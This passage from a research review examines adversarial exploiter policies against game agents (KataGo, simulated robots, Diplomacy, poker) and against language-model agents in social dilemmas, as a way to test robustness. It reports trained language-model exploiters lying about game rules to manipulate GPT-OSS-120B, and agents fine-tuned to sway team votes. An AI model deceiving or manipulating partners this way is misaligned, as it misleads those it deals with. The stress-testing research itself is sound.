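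5. Train new exploiters at other checkpoints, with the same number of steps.

Interpreting the result requires both the exploiter's payoff and the agent's. If the exploiter earns more than a cooperator would in its place while the agent's payoff falls, the exploiter has found a profitable way to defect. If both earn less than they would by cooperating, the agent may be retaliating, or the exploiter may still play badly.

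Incompetence is a problem in games like Commons Harvest, where the exploiter has to learn to find apples before it can take too many. Starting from a copy of a skilled agent would save time but might steer the search towards familiar behaviour. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) started from a random network instead. Their exploiter trained first against an early, weak checkpoint and moved to a stronger one whenever it won often enough.

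### Why a failed attack proves little

No exploiter can earn more than the true best response, so an exploiter's score is a lower bound on what the best response would earn. Timbers and colleagues tested how close a trained exploiter can get. Their method, approximate best response, simulates how the game might continue, using the frozen agent's actual policy to predict its replies. A neural network trained on game outcomes estimates the value of the resulting positions. In card games, the method also samples the hands the frozen agent might hold, based on how its policy would have played each one.

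In two-player Texas hold'em, Timbers and colleagues tested the trained exploiter against simple strategies whose exploitability they could calculate. It found 98.9% of the known exploitability against random play, but only 69% against a player that always calls (1.61 of 2.33 big blinds per game). An older method with a built-in poker rule of thumb found 99.1% against the caller but only 64.6% against random play. Using two different methods is therefore safer than relying on one.

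In chess, the method exploited a checkpoint saved after 50,000 batches of training but none saved after 100,000 or more. Those later agents were still beatable, since even the full agent with search could not beat the chess program Stockfish above level 5. Timbers and colleagues believe that the exploiter never won a game and so had nothing to learn from. A failed attack therefore shows only that one method with one training budget found no exploit.

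In small games, researchers can avoid this uncertainty by calculating the best response exactly. For Leduc poker, a simplified card game, the exact calculation took 30 microseconds and the trained approximation took 150 seconds. An exact calculation is also easy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma if the frozen agent remembers only the last round.

In a social dilemma, the lower bound applies to the exploiter's reward but not to the agent's loss. Suppose a badly trained exploiter always defects against tit-for-tat. The exploiter earns 1.04 points a round and tit-for-tat earns 0.99, but tit-for-tat would earn 2.97 against a true best response. A researcher who reported only the agent's loss would greatly overstate how vulnerable tit-for-tat is to a self-interested partner. Training a harmful exploiter avoids this error because it maximises the agent's loss, so the loss it causes is a lower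 bound on the worst case.

*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a faster method that searches for game settings in which the agent does badly, without training an exploiter.

### Strong agents that lose to weak opponents

Gleave and colleagues trained exploiters against simulated robots that had already trained by self-play for at least 680 million steps, including play against old versions of their opponents. In one game, a runner has to get past a blocker. An ordinary blocker won 47% of the time, while the exploiter won 86% of the time after less than 3% as much training as the runner. The exploiter never stood up. It lay on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner stumbled without being touched.

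To find out why, Gleave and colleagues fixed the runner's view of the blocker's position at a typical starting value. This runner could not respond to what the blocker did, so it lost to an ordinary blocker more often than before, in 78% of games, but it won 99% of games against the exploiter. The exploiter had been winning by influencing what the runner saw. Unfamiliar behavior alone does not explain its success, since blockers that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of games. The attack was less effective in a sumo game, where two of the three victims lost less often to their exploiters than to ordinary opponents.

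These robots were not especially capable, so Wang and colleagues attacked KataGo, a Go program much stronger than any human. KataGo chooses moves by combining a neural network with search, and the number of "visits" measures how much it searches before each move. The first exploiter won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, and training it took 0.13% as much computing power as training KataGo. The exploiter got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the exploiter was ahead under computer scoring rules.

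Wang and colleagues then prevented KataGo from passing early. The first exploiter lost all 1,000 games against this version, so they trained another, which got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. Without search, the patched program lost all 1,048 games. The original program lost 97.3% of games at 4,096 visits, already a superhuman level, and 72% of 50 games at 10 million visits. Its estimated chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of a lost game. Training this exploiter took about 14% as much compute as training KataGo.

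Both exploiters lost to amateur players, so neither had simply become better at Go. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the ring attack from game records and, without computer help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

A successful exploiter's behavior is worth examining. Timbers and colleagues' exploiter beat a strong Go program by leaving stones on the board that human players would have removed as dead. Under human play, the program would then have been awarded the game. In a social dilemma, an exploiter could similarly profit from a quirk in the simulation that has nothing to do with cooperation.

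### Attempts to defend KataGo

KataGo's developer set a small share of training games to start in the middle of a ring attack. The resulting network was nearly immune to the original exploiter, but training the exploiter further brought its win rate back up to 47% at 4,096 visits. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, attacked later versions of this defence and tried two others. In one, they alternated nine times between training an exploiter and training KataGo to resist it. For the other, they built a Go program around a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network, in case KataGo's network design caused the vulnerability.

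| Program attacked | Visits per move | New or retrained exploiter wins |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo with attack positions in training, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| The same defence, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same defence, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| The same defence, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence, last exploiter | 65,536 | 42% |
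| Nine rounds of attack and defence, separate exploiter | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The 27% figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the same research. The exploiters had different amounts of training, so the table can't be used to rank the defences. All the defences remained beatable, though, and all the attacks in the table were variations on the ring. Tseng and colleagues also found a new kind of attack on the December 2023 network, in which KataGo gave away two stones for no good reason. The attack won 91% of games at 512 visits.

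The nine-round defence shows why tests against saved opponents are not enough. With a modest amount of search, the final program usually beat all the exploiters from earlier rounds, so a matrix of results against past opponents would have looked reassuring. But a new exploiter, trained separately with less than 5% of the compute used to train the program, beat it in 81% of games at 512 visits.

The defences did make attacks harder. The separate exploiter won only 4% of games when the program searched with 4,096 visits, and Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any exploiter that stops learning takes little compute. But finding new attacks took 18 times as much compute as learning to resist them, which limited how many the program could practise against.

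### What carries over to social dilemmas

All these games are zero-sum, and the win rates don't measure how often a cooperative agent would lose out. Gleave and colleagues chose zero-sum games because in a collaborative game even the best policy may be exploitable. Aggressive drivers can exploit a driver who brakes when they cut in, but refusing to brake would be worse. The aim in a social dilemma therefore can't be to remove all exploitability even when that makes outcomes worse.

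The reduction to a single-agent problem does carry over, and so does the finding that an agent can do well against familiar opponents and still have severe weaknesses. These may even be easier to find in cooperative agents. Czempin and Gleave (2022), in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, expect policies from zero-sum games to be harder to exploit than those from games with shared gains, where agents may have learned to cooperate in an exploitable way. They did not test this, but it is plausible, because KataGo's training opponents were always trying to beat it, whereas agents in a cooperative group may go a long time without meeting a defector. An exploiter of such a group may be able to succeed just by taking the last apple, without having to confuse the other agents.

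KataGo's checkpoints also differed in their weaknesses. The exploiter that beat the final network also did well against a checkpoint from about a quarter of the way through training, but not against a much earlier one. A researcher who reuses one exploiter at every checkpoint while cooperation is changing could mistake a change in the type of weakness for an improvement.

### How much training an exploit takes

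A chess player who loses to one brilliant line of play is, by the formal definition, as exploitable as one who always resigns, because a best response beats both every time. Timbers and colleagues therefore suggest also measuring how much training an exploiter needs. Czempin and Gleave applied this idea to laser tag, where the shooter gains a point and the target loses one for each hit. They trained five agents by self-play for 25 million steps, then trained three exploiters against each. On average, the exploiters began to outscore their victims after fewer than 15 million steps.

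They then trained agents against populations of opponents that were also learning. With 80 opponents, an exploiter needed almost twice as many steps to beat the agent. Every opponent trained for as long as the agent did, so this protection took about 81 times as much computation as training the agent alone.

The ranking also depended on when the measurement stopped. Exploiters of the self-play agents got worse on average after 20 million steps, while exploiters of the population-trained agents kept improving. The self-play agents were more exploitable when judged by how soon an attack first succeeded, but looked less exploitable when judged by the exploiters' final scores. Czempin and Gleave suspect that training against the self-play agents was unstable. Saving the exploiter's best checkpoint would keep a late decline from hiding an exploit it had already found.

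In another of their games, exploiters failed until the researchers added a channel through which players could send each other any of 50 messages. The messages had no effect on rewards, and a perfect player would have ignored them. A policy's apparent robustness may thus depend on details of the game that seem irrelevant to the task.

In a social dilemma, it is better to count an exploiter as successful when it earns more than a cooperator would in its place than when it outscores the victim. Tit-for-tat never outscores its partner, while a defector often does so but hurts itself. Some exploiters will never reach this threshold, and the researcher should report them as needing more than the full training budget instead of leaving them out. Training an exploiter against unconditional cooperators would also help. If that takes 4 million steps in Commons Harvest and exploiting the agent under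 test takes 5 million, most of the effort probably went into learning to harvest, not into overcoming a defence.

### One exploiter among six copies

With more than two players, the usual test places one exploiter among copies of the frozen agent. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (Anthony, Eccles and colleagues, 2020) did this in a version of Diplomacy without talking. Diplomacy is a seven-player board game of conquest where players need one another's support to win. The exploiter looked one turn ahead. It sampled possible orders for its own units, tried each against sampled orders from the other six players, and chose the one that a neural network rated best on average.

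The strongest exploiters won 48% of games against fully trained agents, compared with an equal share of one in seven, or about 14%. The strongest exploit changed little during training, even though nearly every checkpoint in the runs that Anthony and colleagues compared had beaten all its predecessors.

Anthony and colleagues also tried a more limited exploiter, because people had learned to exploit earlier Diplomacy programs after only a few games. It took its candidate moves from a network that imitates human players, and its ratings from a separate training run. This exploiter became less successful as the agents' training went on. When both exploiters used four samples of the other players' orders, the limited one won about 13 percentage points more than an equal share against one of the final agents, compared with 34 for the strongest exploiter. Training had made the agents harder to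 exploit without prior experience of them, but not harder for an exploiter that could use the agent's own network.

Low exploitability can also have an undesirable cause. Anthony and colleagues point out that agents could score well on the limited test by all playing prearranged moves and uniting against anyone who deviates. In Commons Harvest, a group that fires at every stranger would be equally hard to exploit. A second test with a restrained newcomer would show whether the group can tell a greedy harvester from a cooperative one.

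Training a single exploiter also doesn't measure what several could do together. In Melting Pot's version of Commons Harvest, groups trained on shared reward did much worse with six greedy visitors than with two, so varying the number of exploiters would make sense too.

### Tracking exploitability across checkpoints

Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reasoning*, applied the full procedure to successive checkpoints of Solly, an agent that plays Liar's Poker at the level of elite human players. Each player holds a few hidden digits, and players take turns bidding on how many times a digit appears across all the hands. The player who makes the final bid wins 1 unit from every other player if the bid is correct and pays each of them 1 unit if it is wrong.

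In the three-player game, the researchers trained an exploiter for a million steps against two frozen copies of Solly. They trained a separate exploiter for each seat in case the order of bidding mattered. They tested each exploiter over 1,000 rounds every 5,000 steps and reported the average of the last ten tests. Exploiters earned about 1 unit per round against an early checkpoint (10,000 training steps) but only about 0.25 against much later ones. A player that won every round by bidding would earn 2. The seat made no material difference.

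The decline could mean that Solly became harder to exploit, or that a million steps were no longer enough to find its weaknesses. Dewey and colleagues tried an exploiter with hidden layers four times as large, and it did no better, so network size was probably not the limit. Training time or the learning method may still have limited the exploiter, and Dewey and colleagues describe their scores as lower bounds.

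For a cooperative group that is losing its defences, the curve should rise instead. An imperfect exploiter might miss the start of that rise, so a researcher who gets a flat curve should check that the exploiter can find weaknesses at all. One way is to plant a known weakness, for example by altering a copy of a late checkpoint so that it never retaliates. If the exploiter can't profit from that copy within the same budget, its failure against the original is not evidence of a working defence.

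## Language-model agents trained in social dilemmas: the measurements compared

In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) tracked agents' rewards during training, then paired the same agents with fixed partners and trained other agents to exploit them. The agents were language models, which learn a good deal about games and social norms before this training begins. They may therefore start out somewhat cooperative, and that cooperation could decline from the first training step.

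### Three games for two players

Each game lasts ten rounds. One is the repeated prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The models' training data probably includes descriptions of it, so the instructions label the moves A and B and leave out the game's name.

In Split No-Comm, the players divide hats, books and balls without talking. An item is worth either 1 or 10 to each player, both can see all the values, and they value at least one kind of item differently. Each player requests a number of items of each kind. If there are q items and the players request p₁ and p₂, player 1 receives

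q × p₁ / max(q, p₁ + p₂)

Players therefore get what they asked for if there is enough, and otherwise a share in proportion to their requests.

Trust-and-Split adds private information and conversation. Each player receives a secret hand of rock, paper or scissors, and the two then divide ten coins. A coin is worth 10 to the player with the winning hand and 1 to the other. Each player sends a message and then requests a share of the coins. The hands and requests become public before the next round, so each player can respond if the other lied or was greedy.

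The rules of Trust-and-Split set two reference points for scores. If the player with the winning hand always takes all ten coins, each player averages 50 points a round over many rounds. If both players always request all ten coins, they get five each, worth 50 points to one and 5 to the other, for an average of 27.5.

### Ordinary training and Advantage Alignment

For ordinary multi-agent reinforcement learning, Piche and colleagues used a version of GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a common method for training language models. Each agent learned from its own reward in self-play. The method runs several games from the same random starting conditions. An action's advantage is how much more the agent earned from that point on than in the other games, and training makes actions with a positive advantage more likely. A second set of agents learned from the sum of both players' rewards.

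Advantage Alignment, which Juan Duque and colleagues developed for small networks, changes what counts as a good action. It replaces agent 1's advantage in round t with

A₁(t) + βγ A₂(t) Σ γ^(t−k) A₁(k), summed over all earlier rounds k

A₁ and A₂ are the two players' advantages, β sets the strength of the extra term, and γ, which is below 1, gives older rounds less weight. The sum measures how well the earlier rounds went for agent 1. Training reinforces actions that help the partner if those rounds went well, and actions that hurt the partner if they went badly.

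Suppose β is 1, γ is 0.9, and an action has an advantage of −0.5 for agent 1 and 1 for its partner. If agent 1 had an advantage of 2 in the only earlier round, the new value is −0.5 + 0.9 × 1.8 = 1.12, so training makes the generous action more likely. If the earlier advantage was −2, the new value is −2.12 and training makes the action less likely. Agents trained this way learned something close to tit-for-tat. The calculation requires the partner's advantages during training, but the trained agent plays without them.

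### What the training curves showed

Ordinary training ended at the selfish payoff level in all three games. In the prisoner's dilemma, every model started above that level and drifted down to it. In the two splitting games, Qwen models briefly rose above it before falling back, while Llama and Gemma models started low and went straight to it. The final rewards in these two games are the same, even though the Qwen models gained cooperation during training and then lost it, and the Llama and Gemma models never cooperated.

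The selfish agents in Trust-and-Split told each other the truth about their hands and then requested all the coins, so checking only their messages would not have revealed their selfishness.

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) reports the same outcome with a much smaller model, Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters, and a different learning method, PPO. When two agents each learned from their own reward in the prisoner's dilemma, both ended at 1 point a round, the payoff for mutual defection, in all five seeds.

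### The better self-play score and the weaker defence

A scripted defector cannot hold a conversation, so Piche and colleagues used agents from ordinary training as the defectors in Trust-and-Split. They ran eight seeds of each kind of agent and 256 games per seed. The average rewards per round were:

| Trained on | With its own kind | Against defectors | Defectors then earn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summed reward | 49.9 | 17.5 | 50.6 |
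| Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Own reward (the defectors) | 27.5 | 27.5 | 27.5 |

The agents trained on summed reward have the best self-play score, close to the maximum, and the worst score against defectors. They lose about two-thirds of their reward when they face defectors, much like the groups trained on shared reward that met two greedy visitors in Melting Pot. Even an honest player that requests ten coins with the winning hand and none with the losing one would average 25 against an opponent that always requests everything. The summed-reward agents got 17.5, so they were evidently giving up coins worth 10 each to them.

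This weakness is hardly visible in the defectors' own reward. They earn 50.6 against the summed-reward agents, who earn 49.9 against one another, so a partner gains only 0.7 points by defecting. Even an exploiter that took every coin in every round would average only 55. The damage is visible in the summed-reward agents' score, which is 32.4 points lower against defectors than in self-play. Against Advantage Alignment agents, a defector earns 30.0, less than the 41.6 that another Advantage Alignment agent earns in the same position.

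Advantage Alignment agents were less generous to some cooperative partners than to others. When paired with the summed-reward agents, they earned 44.9 and their partners earned 37.1. The gap was wider in Split No-Comm, where they earned 134 and a scripted partner that always divided the items efficiently earned 102.7.

An untrained model told to play tit-for-tat behaved similarly in the prisoner's dilemma, but it did not cooperate robustly in either splitting game.

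### Two selfish runs in eight

The 41.6 average for Advantage Alignment in Trust-and-Split covers eight seeds, two of which ended at the reward for constant defection. If those two scored 27.5, the other six averaged about 46.3, so 41.6 is not typical of either group. Two seeds in Split No-Comm also stayed at the selfish level, and one seed in the prisoner's dilemma was unstable.

The selfish runs lower the average for cooperation but slightly raise the average for robustness. If the selfish runs earned 27.5 against defectors, the six cooperative runs earned only about 25.8, less than the overall average of 26.2. The difference is small here, but readers could see it only if both scores were reported for each seed.

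These failures may reflect a breakdown in the training process rather than changing incentives. In the failed runs, the probabilities the model assigned to its words when generating them stopped matching those used in the training calculation. The updates became unreliable, the agents' language degraded, and they often failed to answer in the required format. A researcher who logs formatting errors alongside reward could tell this kind of breakdown from agents learning that greedy play earns more reward.

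### Exploiters of frozen and learning agents

Piche and colleagues next used ordinary reinforcement learning to train new agents, based on Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion parameters, against frozen opponents in Trust-and-Split. One opponent was GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, set to low reasoning effort. The new agents did badly against it at first, but began to exploit it after about 50 training steps, and their advantage then grew. They sometimes falsely claimed that scissors beat rock, which would have made the coins worth more to them, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted this and requested fewer coins.

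An agent trained to exploit GPT-5 nano succeeded after about 150 steps, though Piche and colleagues ran only one seed. Both opponents are 2025 models run at low effort, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026.

Against frozen Advantage Alignment agents, exploiters trained with the same method learned to cooperate instead. This failure is more informative because the method had already found exploits in this game, but a better exploiter might still succeed. Each exploiter of GPT-OSS-120B also ran for about 56 hours, compared with about 12 for each exploiter of the Advantage Alignment agents. Much of the extra time may have gone into running the larger opponent, so the number of training steps would be a fairer comparison.

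The results for the exploiter and the fixed defectors are consistent. The defectors earned slightly more than the Advantage Alignment agents they played (30.0 against 26.2), but an exploiter that maximises its own reward has no reason to copy them when it can earn more by cooperating.

Tests against a frozen opponent don't show whether an agent can be exploited while it is still learning. Garcia Segura and colleagues trained what they call a shaper against a partner that was still learning. The partner updated its policy after every game, while the shaper updated only after five games and so learned how its own moves affected the partner's training. In the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper ended with 3.96 points a round, close to the maximum, and its partner with 0.10, less than it would have got if both had defected. The shaper cut its own cooperation sharply, held it at a level that kept the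 partner cooperating, and then gradually stopped cooperating.

A checkpoint no longer learns, so a shaper cannot steer it toward a worse policy. The exploiter tests therefore don't show whether an Advantage Alignment agent would stay safe if it kept training against a shaper.

### Training against past agents

Researchers can use old checkpoints to train agents as well as to test them. An Advantage Alignment agent plays half of its games against an earlier version of itself, taken from a buffer of saved agents. Storing many versions takes little space because training changes only a small set of weights added to the model.

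Piche and colleagues removed parts of the method in turn, training three seeds of each reduced version. The average rewards were:

| Version | Prisoner's dilemma | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 2.96 | 111.4 | 41.3 |
| Without the buffer | 2.84 | 82.7 | 42.1 |
| With the buffer, without the alignment term | 1.0 | 83.5 | 29.0 |

The buffer made a large difference only in Split No-Comm, where all three runs without it ended close to the selfish level. If each run had a one-in-four chance of turning selfish regardless of the buffer, as the full method's record suggests, all three would do so by chance only once in 64 attempts. In Trust-and-Split, all three runs without the buffer cooperated. This is weaker evidence that the buffer is unnecessary there, because three runs with a one-in-four chance of turning selfish would all cooperate 42% of the time.

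In every run without the alignment term, the agents became selfish even though they practiced against a buffer of past agents. One likely reason is that the buffer holds only strategies the run has already produced. Once the agents become selfish, the newer entries are selfish too, and an agent that meets them has little reason to cooperate.

The table gives only average rewards, so it doesn't show whether the buffer kept agents from losing to older versions of themselves, which is the usual purpose of such buffers. A cross-checkpoint matrix for runs with and without the buffer would show this.

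Training with a more varied set of partners can produce cooperation without any special learning rule. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, trained small sequence models, which are not language models, on the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each agent played half of its games against another learner and the rest against fixed strategies with random probabilities of cooperating in the first round and after each possible outcome. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the agents learned to cooperate with one another. They ended in mutual defection if they trained without the fixed strategies or were told at the start which partner they faced.

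Weis and colleagues attribute this to exploitability. An agent that has to work out who its partner is learns to adapt during the game, which lets its partner take advantage of it. To check this, they froze an adaptive agent and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to push the adaptive one into cooperating on unfair terms. When two such exploiters trained together, each pushed the other towards cooperation.

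In this account, a weakness that an exploiter test would flag also makes cooperation possible. But the frozen agent had trained only against fixed strategies, so the experiment doesn't measure how exploitable the final cooperative agents are. Trying a similar pool of random strategies in the language-model games would show whether variety can replace the alignment term.

### One model family and two players

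Advantage Alignment worked only with models from the Qwen 2.5 family. When Piche and colleagues trained Olmo 3, another 7-billion-parameter model, on Trust-and-Split with the same settings, all three runs broke down after about 400 steps and produced malformed text. They did not adjust the settings for Olmo, so the method might still work with it. For Qwen, they had used a different strength of the alignment term in each game, choosing the smallest value that reliably led away from selfish outcomes.

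All three games have two players. The formula extends to larger groups, and *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) does this by adding up the advantages of all the other agents. But in a group it is harder to punish only the greedy player. If one of five players in a splitting game is greedy and another responds by requesting everything, the three cooperators lose as well.

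Piche and colleagues offer no worst-case guarantee, and note that it isn't straightforward to define one when players' interests partly coincide. They also paired agents by seed, so Advantage Alignment agents from different runs never played each other. Cross-play between seeds would show whether the agents depend on private conventions, which free conversation gives them ample opportunity to develop. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (2026) reports that cooperation survived this test for another training method in simple matrix games.

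### Partners from other models

Pairing different language models can undo cooperation even when nobody trains an exploiter. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) describes larger models that always cooperated with copies of themselves in the prisoner's dilemma. When paired with an 8-billion-parameter model that defects, every one of them ended up in mutual defection. Self-play could not have predicted this collapse. The larger models did defend themselves, however, unlike the summed-reward agents in Trust-and-Split.

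Hsing, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Align Once*, trained for the opposite quality. In their game, two teams of five language-model agents repeatedly choose whether to cooperate, and each team decides by debate and vote. They fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on persuasive arguments for cooperation. One fine-tuned agent among four unmodified copies of the model raised the team's cooperation rate from 24.8% to 62.2% in scenarios outside its training. It also raised cooperation among unfamiliar teammates, from about 65% to 92% with Llama models and by a smaller, more variable amount with Mistral models.

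Hsing and colleagues removed retaliatory reasoning from the training data. Their "robustness" score is higher when a team keeps cooperating after the other side has exploited it, which is nearly the opposite of what Piche and colleagues mean by the term. In the game, a team that cooperates against a defecting team loses 6 points a round, while one that defects back loses 3. A team with a higher cooperation rate can therefore be easier to exploit.

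One agent given the same kind of training, but to argue for defection, cut cooperation among Llama models from 62% to 13%. An agent can exploit such a team by joining it and winning the vote, without having to play against it.

Cooperation and payoffs also moved in opposite directions in an experiment by Madmoun and Lahlou (2025), reported in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*. Four models could contribute to a common fund and pay to punish one another. Allowing one-word messages raised contributions from 48% to 71% but lowered the average payoff from 184.4 to 127.5. Madmoun and Lahlou attribute the lower payoff to exploitation and punishment of agents that had signalled their willingness to cooperate.

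Training on an agent's own reward can produce skills that carry over to unfamiliar partners too. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes a 30-billion-parameter bargaining agent that learned to secure more of the available gains, including from stronger models it had not trained with. This result is consistent with the exploiters' success against GPT-OSS-120B, although bargaining over a price is not a social dilemma.

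### Cooperation over longer histories

A language model's behaviour can change during a game without further training, because the record of earlier rounds becomes part of its input. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) ran seven models in four social dilemmas for up to 500 rounds and varied how many past rounds the input included. Longer histories reduced cooperation in 18 of the 28 model-game combinations. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92.1% of the time with two rounds of history and 20.6% with 80.

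*Coopshift* (2026) compares released versions of open models from seven families, each playing copies of itself. Every version that had received post-training (the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant) cooperated less on average with up to 40 visible rounds than with two.

Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B, one of the affected models, on examples of reasoning about long-term consequences. With 80 visible rounds, cooperation rose by between 14.7 and 79.3 percentage points across the four games, although the examples came from only one of them. But 98% of those examples ended in cooperation, and in the tests the model played with copies of itself. It may have learned to judge when cooperation is beneficial, or it may cooperate with anyone. Only a test with a defector would distinguish these possibilities.

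The ten-round games that Piche and colleagues used also do not show whether Advantage Alignment agents would still cooperate after 80 rounds. Longer histories would test the agents' defence as well, because an agent might become too quick to punish after one old betrayal or too slow to detect a new one.
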